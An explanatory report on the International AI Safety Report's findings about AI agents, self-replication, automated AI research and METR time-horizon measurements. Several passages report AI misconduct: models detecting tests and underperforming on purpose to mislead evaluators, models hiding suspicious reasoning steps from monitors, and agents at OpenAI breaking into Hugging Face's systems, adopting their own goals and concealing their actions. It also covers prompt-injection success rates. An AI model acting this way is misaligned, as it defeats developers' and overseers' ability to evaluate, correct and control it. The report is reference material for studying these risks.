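# What the International AI Safety Report concluded about autonomous agents, self-replication and automated AI research, 2024 to 2026

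## What the International AI Safety Report is and how it is written

The International AI Safety Report is a government-backed review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs it. Between May 2024 and February 2026 it appeared as an interim report, two full editions and two short updates, which cover many risks, from deepfakes to biological weapons. Three of an AI system's potential abilities bear most directly on whether people can keep control of it: working alone for long stretches, copying itself to other computers, and doing the research that produces better AI.

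### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

The project began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had proposed a global expert panel the week before. He named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the inspiration in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). According to the summit chair's statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023), the countries present agreed to support the work, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead it.

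The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the ground rules on 1 February 2024. The writers were to synthesise existing literature. Because the field moves quickly, they could cite work that had not passed peer review, as long as the sources were of high quality. Reports "will be neutral on policy issues and will not make policy recommendations", so the writers can assess how well a safeguard works but cannot advise a government to require it. In an interview at the 2026 launch, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio made the case for an international agreement as an AI researcher, not as the Report's Chair.

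Each of the three long publications was published in time for an international summit. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim findings of 75 experts at Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), drew on 96 experts and preceded the Paris summit. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 and preceded the summit in India. Two Key Updates, both titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out between the full editions because a yearly volume was too slow. The first covered capabilities and the second covered safeguards.

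| Publication | Date | Evidence cut-off | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | No later than May 2024 | Capabilities, risks and technical mitigations of general-purpose AI |
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | 5 December 2024, plus a Chair's note on later results | The same subjects, with more on open-weight models and on gaps in the evidence |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | At least August 2025 | New capabilities and what they imply for several critical risks |
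| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | At least October 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | Evidence published before December 2025 | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and their management |

The cut-offs for the interim report and the two updates are inferred from their publication dates and the dated material in them. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) gives the publication date of the Second Key Update, and *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, gives that of the second edition.

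OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, in the roughly eight weeks between the end of writing on 5 December 2024 and the report's publication on 29 January 2025. Bengio added a note at the front in response. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach, and he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were finished. He also wrote that the results showed a need to understand how AI developers' growing use of AI might change the speed of AI development.

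The second edition covers only "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It keeps loss of control but drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, each of which had a chapter in the first edition. One reason for the narrower scope was to divide the work with the United Nations, whose new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looks at AI's effects more broadly. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to the United Nations. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), so agreement between the report and the panel should not count as two independent opinions.

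### Who decides, and who only comments

Under the 2024 rules, Bengio makes the final decisions on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the final wording. The published editions describe this slightly differently, with the independent experts who write the Report, led by the Chair, jointly having full discretion over its content. This probably means that the team writes the Report and the Chair settles any questions that the team or its advisers cannot. Neither account gives any government a veto. The rules formally covered only the interim report and the first edition, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web page last updated in July 2025, still presents them as the Report's working principles.

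The British government helps administer the report through its AI Security Institute, which runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works. The secretariat advises the Chair on whom to recruit, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The UK agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a long-term international home (UK government, 2025). Bengio wrote in both the interim report and the first edition that the UK had agreed to complete independence for the scientists.

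More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. The rest came mostly from universities, think tanks and non-profit research groups, and none listed an AI developer as an employer.

Drafts go through outside readers in two rounds. Specialists in each subject comment on early drafts. The writers then put together a consolidated draft for three sets of readers:

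- The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate. Some are academics and some are officials.
- The senior advisers, a group of well-known researchers. In 2026 they included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton.
- Companies and civil society organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft commented on both editions. OpenAI appears only on the 2026 list, and the Chinese developer Zhipu only on the 2025 one.

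After that, the writing team, the chapter leads, the lead writers and the Chair review the comments and adopt those they think appropriate. Under the 2024 rules, the panel must meet at least twice during the work on each report, and its members see a near-final version. If they still disagree at that stage, the Chair decides, and the dissenters may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

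The companies on the list comment on a draft that assesses their own products. They cannot dictate its wording, and the writers mark citations linked to AI companies with an asterisk. But outsiders would find it hard to trace the companies' influence on the text, because the final version does not show who asked for which change.

The panel's stated role has become more modest. In May 2024 Bengio thanked its members for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for comments on the full draft. According to the contributors' pages in the late 2025 updates and the 2026 edition, the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. A country's name on the list means that its government sent someone to read the draft, but not that the government accepts the findings.

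### The missing American nominee

The 2025 list has thirty countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. Each has a named representative. The United States is represented by Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce, who had also sat on the panel for the interim report. The 2026 list has the same countries and organisations, except the United States. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) therefore counts 29 nations. Its recurring phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is correct only when countries and organisations are counted together.

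The United States seems to have left the panel late. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel list of 4 July 2025 still includes an American, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. Both Key Updates, in October and November 2025, still refer to a panel from 30 countries. When the second edition came out in February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it, though he said American officials had given feedback on earlier versions.

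The US government gave no reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a press request for comment. It is unclear whether officials objected to something in the text or were pulling back from international undertakings, as they had in January when the country left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. This account of what happened comes from Bengio. The effect on the content was probably small, because panel members only advise and researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Princeton still helped write the edition. The political damage is more obvious, because the government with more leading AI developers under its jurisdiction than any other is not among those that backed the evidence.

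### The terms

An **AI agent** is a general-purpose AI system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools, with little or no human oversight. For example, an ordinary chatbot suggests flights for a weekend in Lisbon, while an agent compares the fares, pays with a stored card and puts the trip in the calendar.

The model behind a chatbot becomes an agent largely through **scaffolding**, the software that gives it tools, stores notes for it and feeds the result of each step back to it before the next. In the Lisbon case, the scaffolding is the code that opens the browser, passes the fares to the model and carries out the purchase. Better scaffolding can improve results without any change to the model, so a test score measures the two together.

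The **time horizon** is the usual measure of how much an agent can do alone. It is the length of the tasks an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. If an agent fixes half of the software faults that take an experienced programmer two hours, and fewer of those that take longer, its 50% time horizon is two hours, even if the agent itself finishes in ten minutes. Its 80% time horizon is shorter. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced in February 2026 that AI systems could complete some programming tasks that take a person "multiple hours", while the edition itself gives "about half an hour" for what agents can do *reliably*. The two statements are compatible because they use different standards of success.

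The Report defines **loss of control** as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If an office's ordering software starts buying the wrong paper and the manager can close the program, that is a malfunction. It would be loss of control if the software were running on machines that nobody could find, with money to pay for them, and stopping it meant shutting down much of the network. The UN panel uses a looser definition, requiring only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. An agent that escapes control for a weekend before engineers stop it could meet the UN panel's definition but not the Report's.

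**Self-replication** means that an AI system creates or maintains copies of itself on other hardware. For example, an agent with access to a firm's cloud account could rent a second server, copy its own files there and run them. The Report also uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also includes the ability to adjust to new surroundings.

**AI R&D automation** is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. It can be partial. An engineer who has an agent try twenty training settings overnight, then picks the best one, has automated a small part of the work. If the agent also chose which experiments to run, the automated share would be much larger.

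The Report calls the resulting choice for governments the **evidence dilemma**. Acting early, on thin evidence, may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may allow harm to happen first.

### Why governments watch these three capabilities

Governments cannot measure loss of control before it happens, but they can measure whether agents finish longer tasks, copy themselves in a test environment or do a larger share of AI research. Each of these affects how hard control would be to keep. People have fewer natural opportunities to check an agent that works for hours, and an agent that can copy itself may survive the shutdown of the machine it started on. Bengio and colleagues treat AI that speeds up AI research as one way in which progress before 2030 could "accelerate dramatically", which would give legislators and safety researchers less warning and less time to respond.

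Developers have already acted on indicators of this kind in another field. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. The companies did this without requiring evidence of an attack. A similar threshold for autonomy or self-replication would partly resolve the evidence dilemma, provided the tests measure what they are meant to.

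In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that its developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found all three in a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. The European Commission lists 9 October 2026 as the date of a special meeting of its own scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents, the monitoring of models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

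## The updates of October and November 2025

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion piece for the news site Transformer, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why they would no longer rely on a single yearly edition. They published it on 15 October 2025, the same day as the First Key Update.

Their main example was the reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In January such models were new, and nobody knew how much they would matter. By October all the major developers trained their models to reason this way, and millions of people used them every day. The writers worried that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose their sense of how fast the field is moving. Bengio gave a more practical reason for the update in the press release, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report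 released* (2025), saying it would serve as a bridge to the edition planned for the summit in India.

### How a Key Update differs from a full edition

Each Key Update has fewer than 25 pages before its references, while the 2026 edition of the full report has 220 pages, according to Transformer. Eighteen people wrote the first update and thirteen wrote the second, compared with more than thirty for the 2026 edition.

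The updates are also narrower in scope. The first covers only the areas that had changed most since January, and could omit other subjects altogether. Neither update assesses self-replication, so the series published nothing new on it between January 2025 and February 2026.

Review seems to have been lighter than for a full edition, though there is little documentation of it. The Expert Advisory Panel still commented, but neither update describes a full edition's two rounds of outside reading. The first update acknowledges comments from five outside experts, and the second from three. At least some organisations outside the writing team also took part. *First key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names four Australian contributors from industry and civil society, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy.

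The writers did not publish a drafting schedule, but the first update cites a paper posted in September 2025, so they were still adding evidence within about six weeks of the update's publication, compared with eight weeks for the January edition.

### Agents that work for longer

In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues mainly used test results from two dates to show what had changed. They seldom restated their earlier judgements, so the update shows changes in the AI systems more clearly than changes in their own views. The measurements below come from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

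| Subject | Around the time of the January 2025 edition | First Key Update, October 2025 | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents in general | Small tasks in limited demonstrations | Some multi-step tasks, largely in controlled environments | The writers' own summary |
| 50% time horizon on software and reasoning tasks | 18 minutes a year before the update; about 40 minutes in January 2025 | Over 2 hours in August 2025 | METR |
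| Problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults | About 40% in late 2024; almost none at the start of 2024 | Over 60% | Epoch AI |

The update measures growth in the time horizon from 18 minutes a year earlier, while the opinion piece by Bengio and colleagues measures it from about 40 minutes in January. The second increase looks smaller, but if "over 2 hours" means two hours, the time horizon doubled about every four and a half months in both comparisons.

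The writers attributed much of the progress to training done after a model's first and largest training run. Developers rewarded models for solving problems correctly and gave them more computing power while answering. In earlier years, developers had improved models mostly by making them larger. The writers said this shift matters for governance. For example, a rule that applies only above a certain size of training run could miss a model that improved mainly through later training. They still considered size relevant, since developers also released the four largest models to date in 2025.

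The updates kept several caveats. METR's preliminary analysis of July 2025 found similar rates of improvement in operating a computer by sight and in self-driving, but AI systems started from a lower level in those areas and the evidence was weaker.

Results on office work were also much worse:

- In a customer service simulation by Huang and colleagues, which specialists judged realistic in 90% of cases, the best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks.
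- In a simulated software firm built by Xu and colleagues, the best agents finished 30% of 175 tasks, such as gathering information and writing emails.
- On open-ended web tasks set by Ye and colleagues, such as planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

The writers attribute part of this to agents' lack of continuity. A human employee learns how the office works and whom to ask, but the agents of 2025 could not build up that knowledge. So a time horizon of two hours did not mean that a manager could hand over any two hours of office work. But some of the gap probably comes from comparing older agents with a newer one, since the papers by Xu and Ye first appeared in December 2024 and April 2025, before METR's August result.

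### Coding

The update presents the most evidence on coding, which matters for AI research because much of it is writing and fixing software. Bengio and colleagues wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025, AI systems went from simple assistants to agents that could plan, write, test and repair code in fairly simple projects under idealised conditions.

The updates gave two reasons to be careful with the SWE-bench result. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam found that models reproduced up to 35% of the benchmark's problems word for word, compared with 18% on similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. This suggests that the models had seen the problems in training and were partly remembering the answers. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test that Zheng and colleagues designed to limit that effect, the top reasoning model solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools.

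Evidence on whether these tools save time was mixed. In field experiments at large companies, Cui and colleagues found that developers with an AI code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most. Becker and colleagues at METR ran a smaller controlled study of 16 experienced developers, who took 19% longer when they used AI. Those developers were working on large, complex codebases they knew well, so writing the code themselves may have been faster than explaining the task to an assistant. Engineers at AI companies probably resemble this second group more than the first. If so, the benchmark gains of 2025 are weak evidence that AI was already speeding up AI development, although Becker and colleagues tested tools from early that year.

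Developers used the tools widely but gave them little control. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers reported using AI tools every day, but 47% distrusted the tools somewhat or highly, and most did not use the more agent-like systems. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI had written 30% of the Python functions that American open-source contributors produced in 2024. The update gives no January counterparts for these figures, so they don't measure how fast use was growing.

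### AI in research

The update concluded that AI systems had become useful research assistants but were "not yet autonomous scientists". Pang and colleagues reviewed 153 papers on human-computer interaction that reported using general-purpose AI, and found that researchers used it to understand literature, come up with ideas and analyse data. Kobak and colleagues examined 15 million biomedical abstracts and found stylistic signs of AI use in at least 13.5% of publications from 2024, and in up to 40% in some disciplines. Those signs show that AI helped with the writing, but are little evidence of whether it helped with the science.

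AI systems performed poorly when tested as independent researchers. Beel, Kan and Baumgart evaluated the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that is meant to carry out research and write it up by itself. They found shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and, occasionally, invented results. The update also cited work by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, which it summarised as showing that AI-generated research ideas score lower on quality than human ideas that end up published.

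The update's chapter on biological risk has a different tone. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI "co-scientists" could, in some cases, independently handle parts of research, such as forming hypotheses and designing experiments, that had taken teams of experts weeks or months. Both passages can be true, because an AI system might do one stage of a project well and still fail to complete the whole project. But each passage, read alone, gives a different impression of how far automation had advanced.

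The update has very little on AI research. It notes that better mathematical reasoning also helps with AI research, and it cites AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, as an example of AI's use in optimisation. It does not estimate how much AI was speeding up work inside AI companies, although Bengio had written in January that the field needed to understand this. Nine months later, the series had good data on ordinary programmers and biomedical authors, but still no measurement of AI's contribution to building the next AI systems.

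### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better in the test than in use. The writers included this among the areas where significant new evidence had emerged since late 2024. A small number of studies had documented models identifying a test and producing outputs that misled evaluators about the models' abilities or training objectives. Some models underperformed on purpose. The writers thought this could raise the risk of people losing control of AI systems after release, because developers would know less about what they were releasing.

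The update gave no figure for the claim and hedged it carefully. Most of the evidence came from theoretical models and laboratory experiments, and other research found that models were not yet skilled enough at this to cause harm in use. Much of the work on both sides came from AI companies, including OpenAI's report on GPT-5, and the update marked it with an asterisk. It used the same mark for preprints with at least half their authors working at an AI company.

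The press release made a stronger claim than the update itself. In the update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "may be able to" detect a test and change their behaviour. The press release, carried by PR Newswire, said that models were "increasingly likely" to show awareness of being evaluated and to alter their outputs accordingly. That is a claim about a trend, and the update has no series of measurements to support it.

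One possible remedy was to check the reasoning steps that newer models write out for signs of a plan to mislead. The update called the long-term reliability of this an open question, since researchers had shown that the written steps do not always match how the model reached its answer.

### Safeguards for agents and company thresholds

The Second Key Update followed on 25 November 2025. In the announcement, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025), Bengio presented it as the counterpart to the first, covering what people were doing about the risks. In the update, Bengio and colleagues returned to the written reasoning steps and reported, less hopefully, that when developers give a model feedback based on those steps, it may learn to leave out the suspicious ones and still produce the unwanted output.

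Agents are harder to oversee than chatbots because they act quickly and in more complicated surroundings. Some developers had responded by making users confirm an agent's plan before it acts. This is sensible for an agent that is about to spend money, but it gives up some of the autonomy that makes an agent useful, and it works only if the user reads the plan. (The update has no evidence on how often users do.) The writers also described three proposals for tracing what an agent has done:

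- A secure digital identity for each agent, which others can verify and audit.
- A separate identifier for each running instance, so that investigators can tell two conversations with the same model apart.
- Explicit permissions set by the user, with a log of the agent's actions.

These would help an investigator find out which agent caused harm and on whose authority it acted. All were at an early stage, and the update said it was too soon to judge whether they would work at scale.

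Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards. An agent that reads web pages and emails takes in a lot of text that strangers wrote. According to the developers' own figures, attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, although the rate had been falling.

The companies set out their plans for more dangerous models in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they will test their most capable models and what they will do if the models cross certain thresholds. At least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, more than double the number at the start of 2025. None of the twelve is Chinese. Autonomous behaviour is one of the main risks the frameworks cover, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The update does not give any company's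 threshold for autonomy or mention automated AI research as a category.

The updates gave reasons why the thresholds may be hard to rely on. Many of the measures are voluntary, and companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, with the poorest record on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Many frameworks also fail to connect a capability to the harm it could do in the world. This gap is serious for autonomy, because a company can measure that an agent works alone for two hours and still not know whether to delay a release. Some developers had begun to fill the gap with safety cases, a method from aviation and nuclear engineering in which the developer must argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Few companies had adopted them, and experts disagreed about whether they suit general-purpose AI.

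### Did the updates shorten the delay?

The updates brought new research into the series sooner, though a faster schedule would have shortened the delay further. METR published Becker's study of experienced developers on 10 July 2025, and it appeared in the series 97 days later, on 15 October. Without the update, it could not have appeared until the second edition on 3 February 2026, 208 days after publication. METR's August 2025 measurement of GPT-5's time horizon appeared in the series after about two months instead of about six.

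The update put the best result on SWE-bench Verified at over 60%, but that figure was out of date by the day of publication. According to the announcement on PR Newswire, the best result had passed 70% in the two months since the writers finished the text.

The timing also limited the updates' benefit. Both came out in the last four months before the second edition, after more than eight months without a publication in the series. An update in May or June 2025 would have broken up that longer gap. Some results took much longer than Becker's to appear in the series. A study from mid-December 2024, just after writing closed on the January edition, could not be included for another ten months, unless it was prominent enough for the Chair to mention in his note.

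Updates have drawbacks. Their lighter review makes mistakes more likely, and a government may give a short text with the Report's name on it the same weight as a full edition. Choosing subjects because they changed also tends to give an impression of constant change, though the writers partly guarded against this by reporting what had hardly changed, such as overall employment and wages. The lead writers also had to produce both updates while preparing the second edition. The case for updates still seems stronger, because most of the errors they risk can be corrected within months, whereas officials who use an old estimate of what agents can do may not know that it is old.

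No third Key Update appears to have followed by early October 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources still counted two on 1 June, and no later publication has been found. The series has therefore had no publication since February, a period that includes the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The UN panel's report of September 2026 dealt with the Hugging Face breach. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The First Key Update had stressed in October 2025 that the evidence for misleading behaviour came mainly from laboratories. Bengio described the breach as happening "in a real system, not a laboratory".

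## The 2026 edition on how long agents can work alone

The second edition came out in February 2026, four months after the First Key Update, and its main figure for agents had barely changed. The best systems still succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person just over two hours. Bengio and colleagues also gave a shorter task length for a higher success rate, projected that length to 2030, and described how agents fail.

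Nearly all of these numbers come from a method that METR introduced in March 2025. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox, one of the edition's core writers, calls METR's chart a key reference for the Report. The edition's conclusions about agents are therefore only as reliable as this one measurement.

### What the edition claims

To succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, agents need much simpler tasks of about 25 minutes, according to Bengio and colleagues. Elsewhere the edition gives the task length for 80% success as 30 minutes, which may be 25 rounded up or may reflect a newer model.

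The edition says that the 80% time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate it grows 3.3-fold in a year, which fits the rise the edition reports, from under 10 minutes to half an hour. If the trend continued, agents would complete software projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028, and projects lasting days by the end of the decade.

The 2026 edition includes independent multi-day projects in a table of things that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI cannot do, though the table cites no survey of experts. According to the surrounding text, agents working on longer tasks lose track of their progress, fail to keep to a coherent strategy and cope badly with anything unexpected. For example, a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an entire task.

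The edition warns that people have less opportunity to step in before an agent's mistake causes harm. Current techniques can lower the failure rate, but not to the level many high-stakes uses require.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, wanted a measure of AI ability in units that people understand. They chose the time a task takes a human. The procedure has four steps:

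1. Collect tasks. The first version used two existing sets, HCAST and RE-Bench (which tests AI research engineering), and 66 new short tasks. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.
2. Time people on them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
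3. Run the AI agent on the same tasks several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* puts the number at about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, then find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic curve, which starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. It can be written as

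p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The edition's two figures determine the whole curve. If "just over two hours" is taken as 130 minutes, H is 130 minutes, and b must be about 0.84 for the curve to pass through 80% at 25 minutes. The formula then gives a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task, 25% on an eight-hour task and 16% on a task that takes two eight-hour days. These are averages over tidy software tasks, and the values for long tasks rest on few examples. Still, "cannot" in the table of limitations seems to mean "cannot reliably", since an agent with these success rates would finish some day-long tasks.

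On the same curve, requiring a 90% success rate would limit the agent to tasks of about 10 minutes, and requiring 99% would limit it to tasks of about half a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, does not report a 99% horizon. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

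A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean a 50% chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks rather than as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out.

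The human times also come from people who are new to the work, whom METR compares to freelancers or new employees. A two-hour task in its tests may take much less time for someone who already knows the code.

Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The edition lists poor recovery from errors among agents' failures, and this was still a weakness in 2025, but it was also one of the areas where agents had improved most.

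### Where the seven-month trend leads

The edition describes its projection in words. Starting from 30 minutes in December 2025, when its evidence stops, the seven-month trend is

H80 = 30 minutes × 2^(m/7)

where m is the number of months since then. The table compares this with a four-month doubling. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review gave four months as the rate shown by METR's earlier chart.

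| Date | 80% horizon, doubling every seven months | 80% horizon, doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 49 minutes | 71 minutes |
| December 2027 | 5.4 hours | 32 hours |
| January 2030 | 64 hours | About 2,400 hours |

Sixty-four hours is eight working days, which matches the edition's "days-long" projects. But 2,400 hours is more than a year of full-time work. The 2030 forecast therefore depends far more on the doubling time than on whether the starting figure is 25 or 30 minutes.

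The edition's projection uses a doubling time of seven months, the slower of the available rates. This is the average since 2019 in the study by Kwa and colleagues, who noted that growth may have sped up in 2024. The First Key Update's figures for the 50% horizon imply a doubling about every four and a half months. The long average was a reasonable choice, because short periods contain few models and one unusual result can change the rate a lot. But the edition would have been more useful if it had shown both projections.

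The first test came in May 2026, when METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The seven-month trend gives 49 minutes for that month and does not reach three hours until June 2027. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would widen the gap.

Even the four-month trend falls well short of this result, partly because of the starting date. The 25-minute figure is for GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025. Doubling it every four months from then gives about two hours for May 2026.

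### Why the old and new figures are hard to compare

METR also changed its test between the two measurements. In January 2026 it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones (*METR time horizons now 10x year*). The edition's figures come from the original tasks, and the Mythos figure from the new set.

This can change a score even when the model stays the same, as happened with GPT-5. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a newer chart on which it is about 3 hours. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its calculations. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours in February and about 12 hours by April.

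These changes weaken the comparison but probably don't explain most of the gap. GPT-5's score changed by about 30%, while the Mythos result was nearly four times the projection. The 80% scores may have shifted by a different amount, so the exact size of the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much faster AI improved than projected. It still seems fairly safe to conclude that AI did improve faster.

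*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the individual horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the edition's two-hour figure could mean anything from about one hour to five. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger testers did the harder tasks, which the data could not rule out.

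Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

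The year of progress the edition reports, from under 10 minutes to 30, falls inside the easy range. In February, this might have been a reason to expect the next doublings to take longer, but the results since then make the projection look too cautious.

### Was the two-hour figure already out of date?

The edition's figure for the 50% horizon was out of date when it was published. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025, 46 days earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, more than double the edition's figure. The result was well known by then. On 3 January, the host of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, used it as the opening example of what a time horizon means in the episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

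The edition omits METR's measurement because it came after the evidence cut-off, although Anthropic had released the model in November. The first edition dealt with a similar problem by adding a note from the Chair about o3. Such a note would have helped here, since the edition uses the present tense to describe what "the most capable systems" can do.

The 80% figure was much less out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 27 minutes at that standard. GPT-5 had scored 25, up from a previous best of 20, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts that tracked METR's results. So the half-hour in the edition's summary of key developments was still accurate on the day the edition came out.

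Both results can be right because the new model's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. The same formula gives Claude Opus 4.5 about a 43% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task, compared with 25% under the edition's figures. An employer who needed dependable help with short tasks would have noticed little difference, but the gap would have been large for someone judging what an agent might sometimes achieve.

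The December result was also uncertain. METR's upper estimate for the model was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too little data on long tasks.

### METR's readings in 2026

| Model | When METR published the reading | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | Original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | Original |
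| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | About 1 h | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | Roughly 16 h | 3 h 6 min | Time Horizon 1.1 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% figure includes the March correction and the 80% figure does not.

METR's estimates rose quickly and became more uncertain. METR can measure a model's time horizon accurately only if the test includes tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its 50% horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

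Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's test. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please!, reported its 50% horizon as roughly 16 hours. When METR added the model on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The test therefore could not show with any confidence that a later model was twice as capable, even if it was.

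In June METR further warned that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. The model still had no entry on METR's page in August. METR publishes only estimates it is confident in there, and says the page is not a complete record of the most capable models, so a gap in the chart during the summer is not evidence that progress had slowed.

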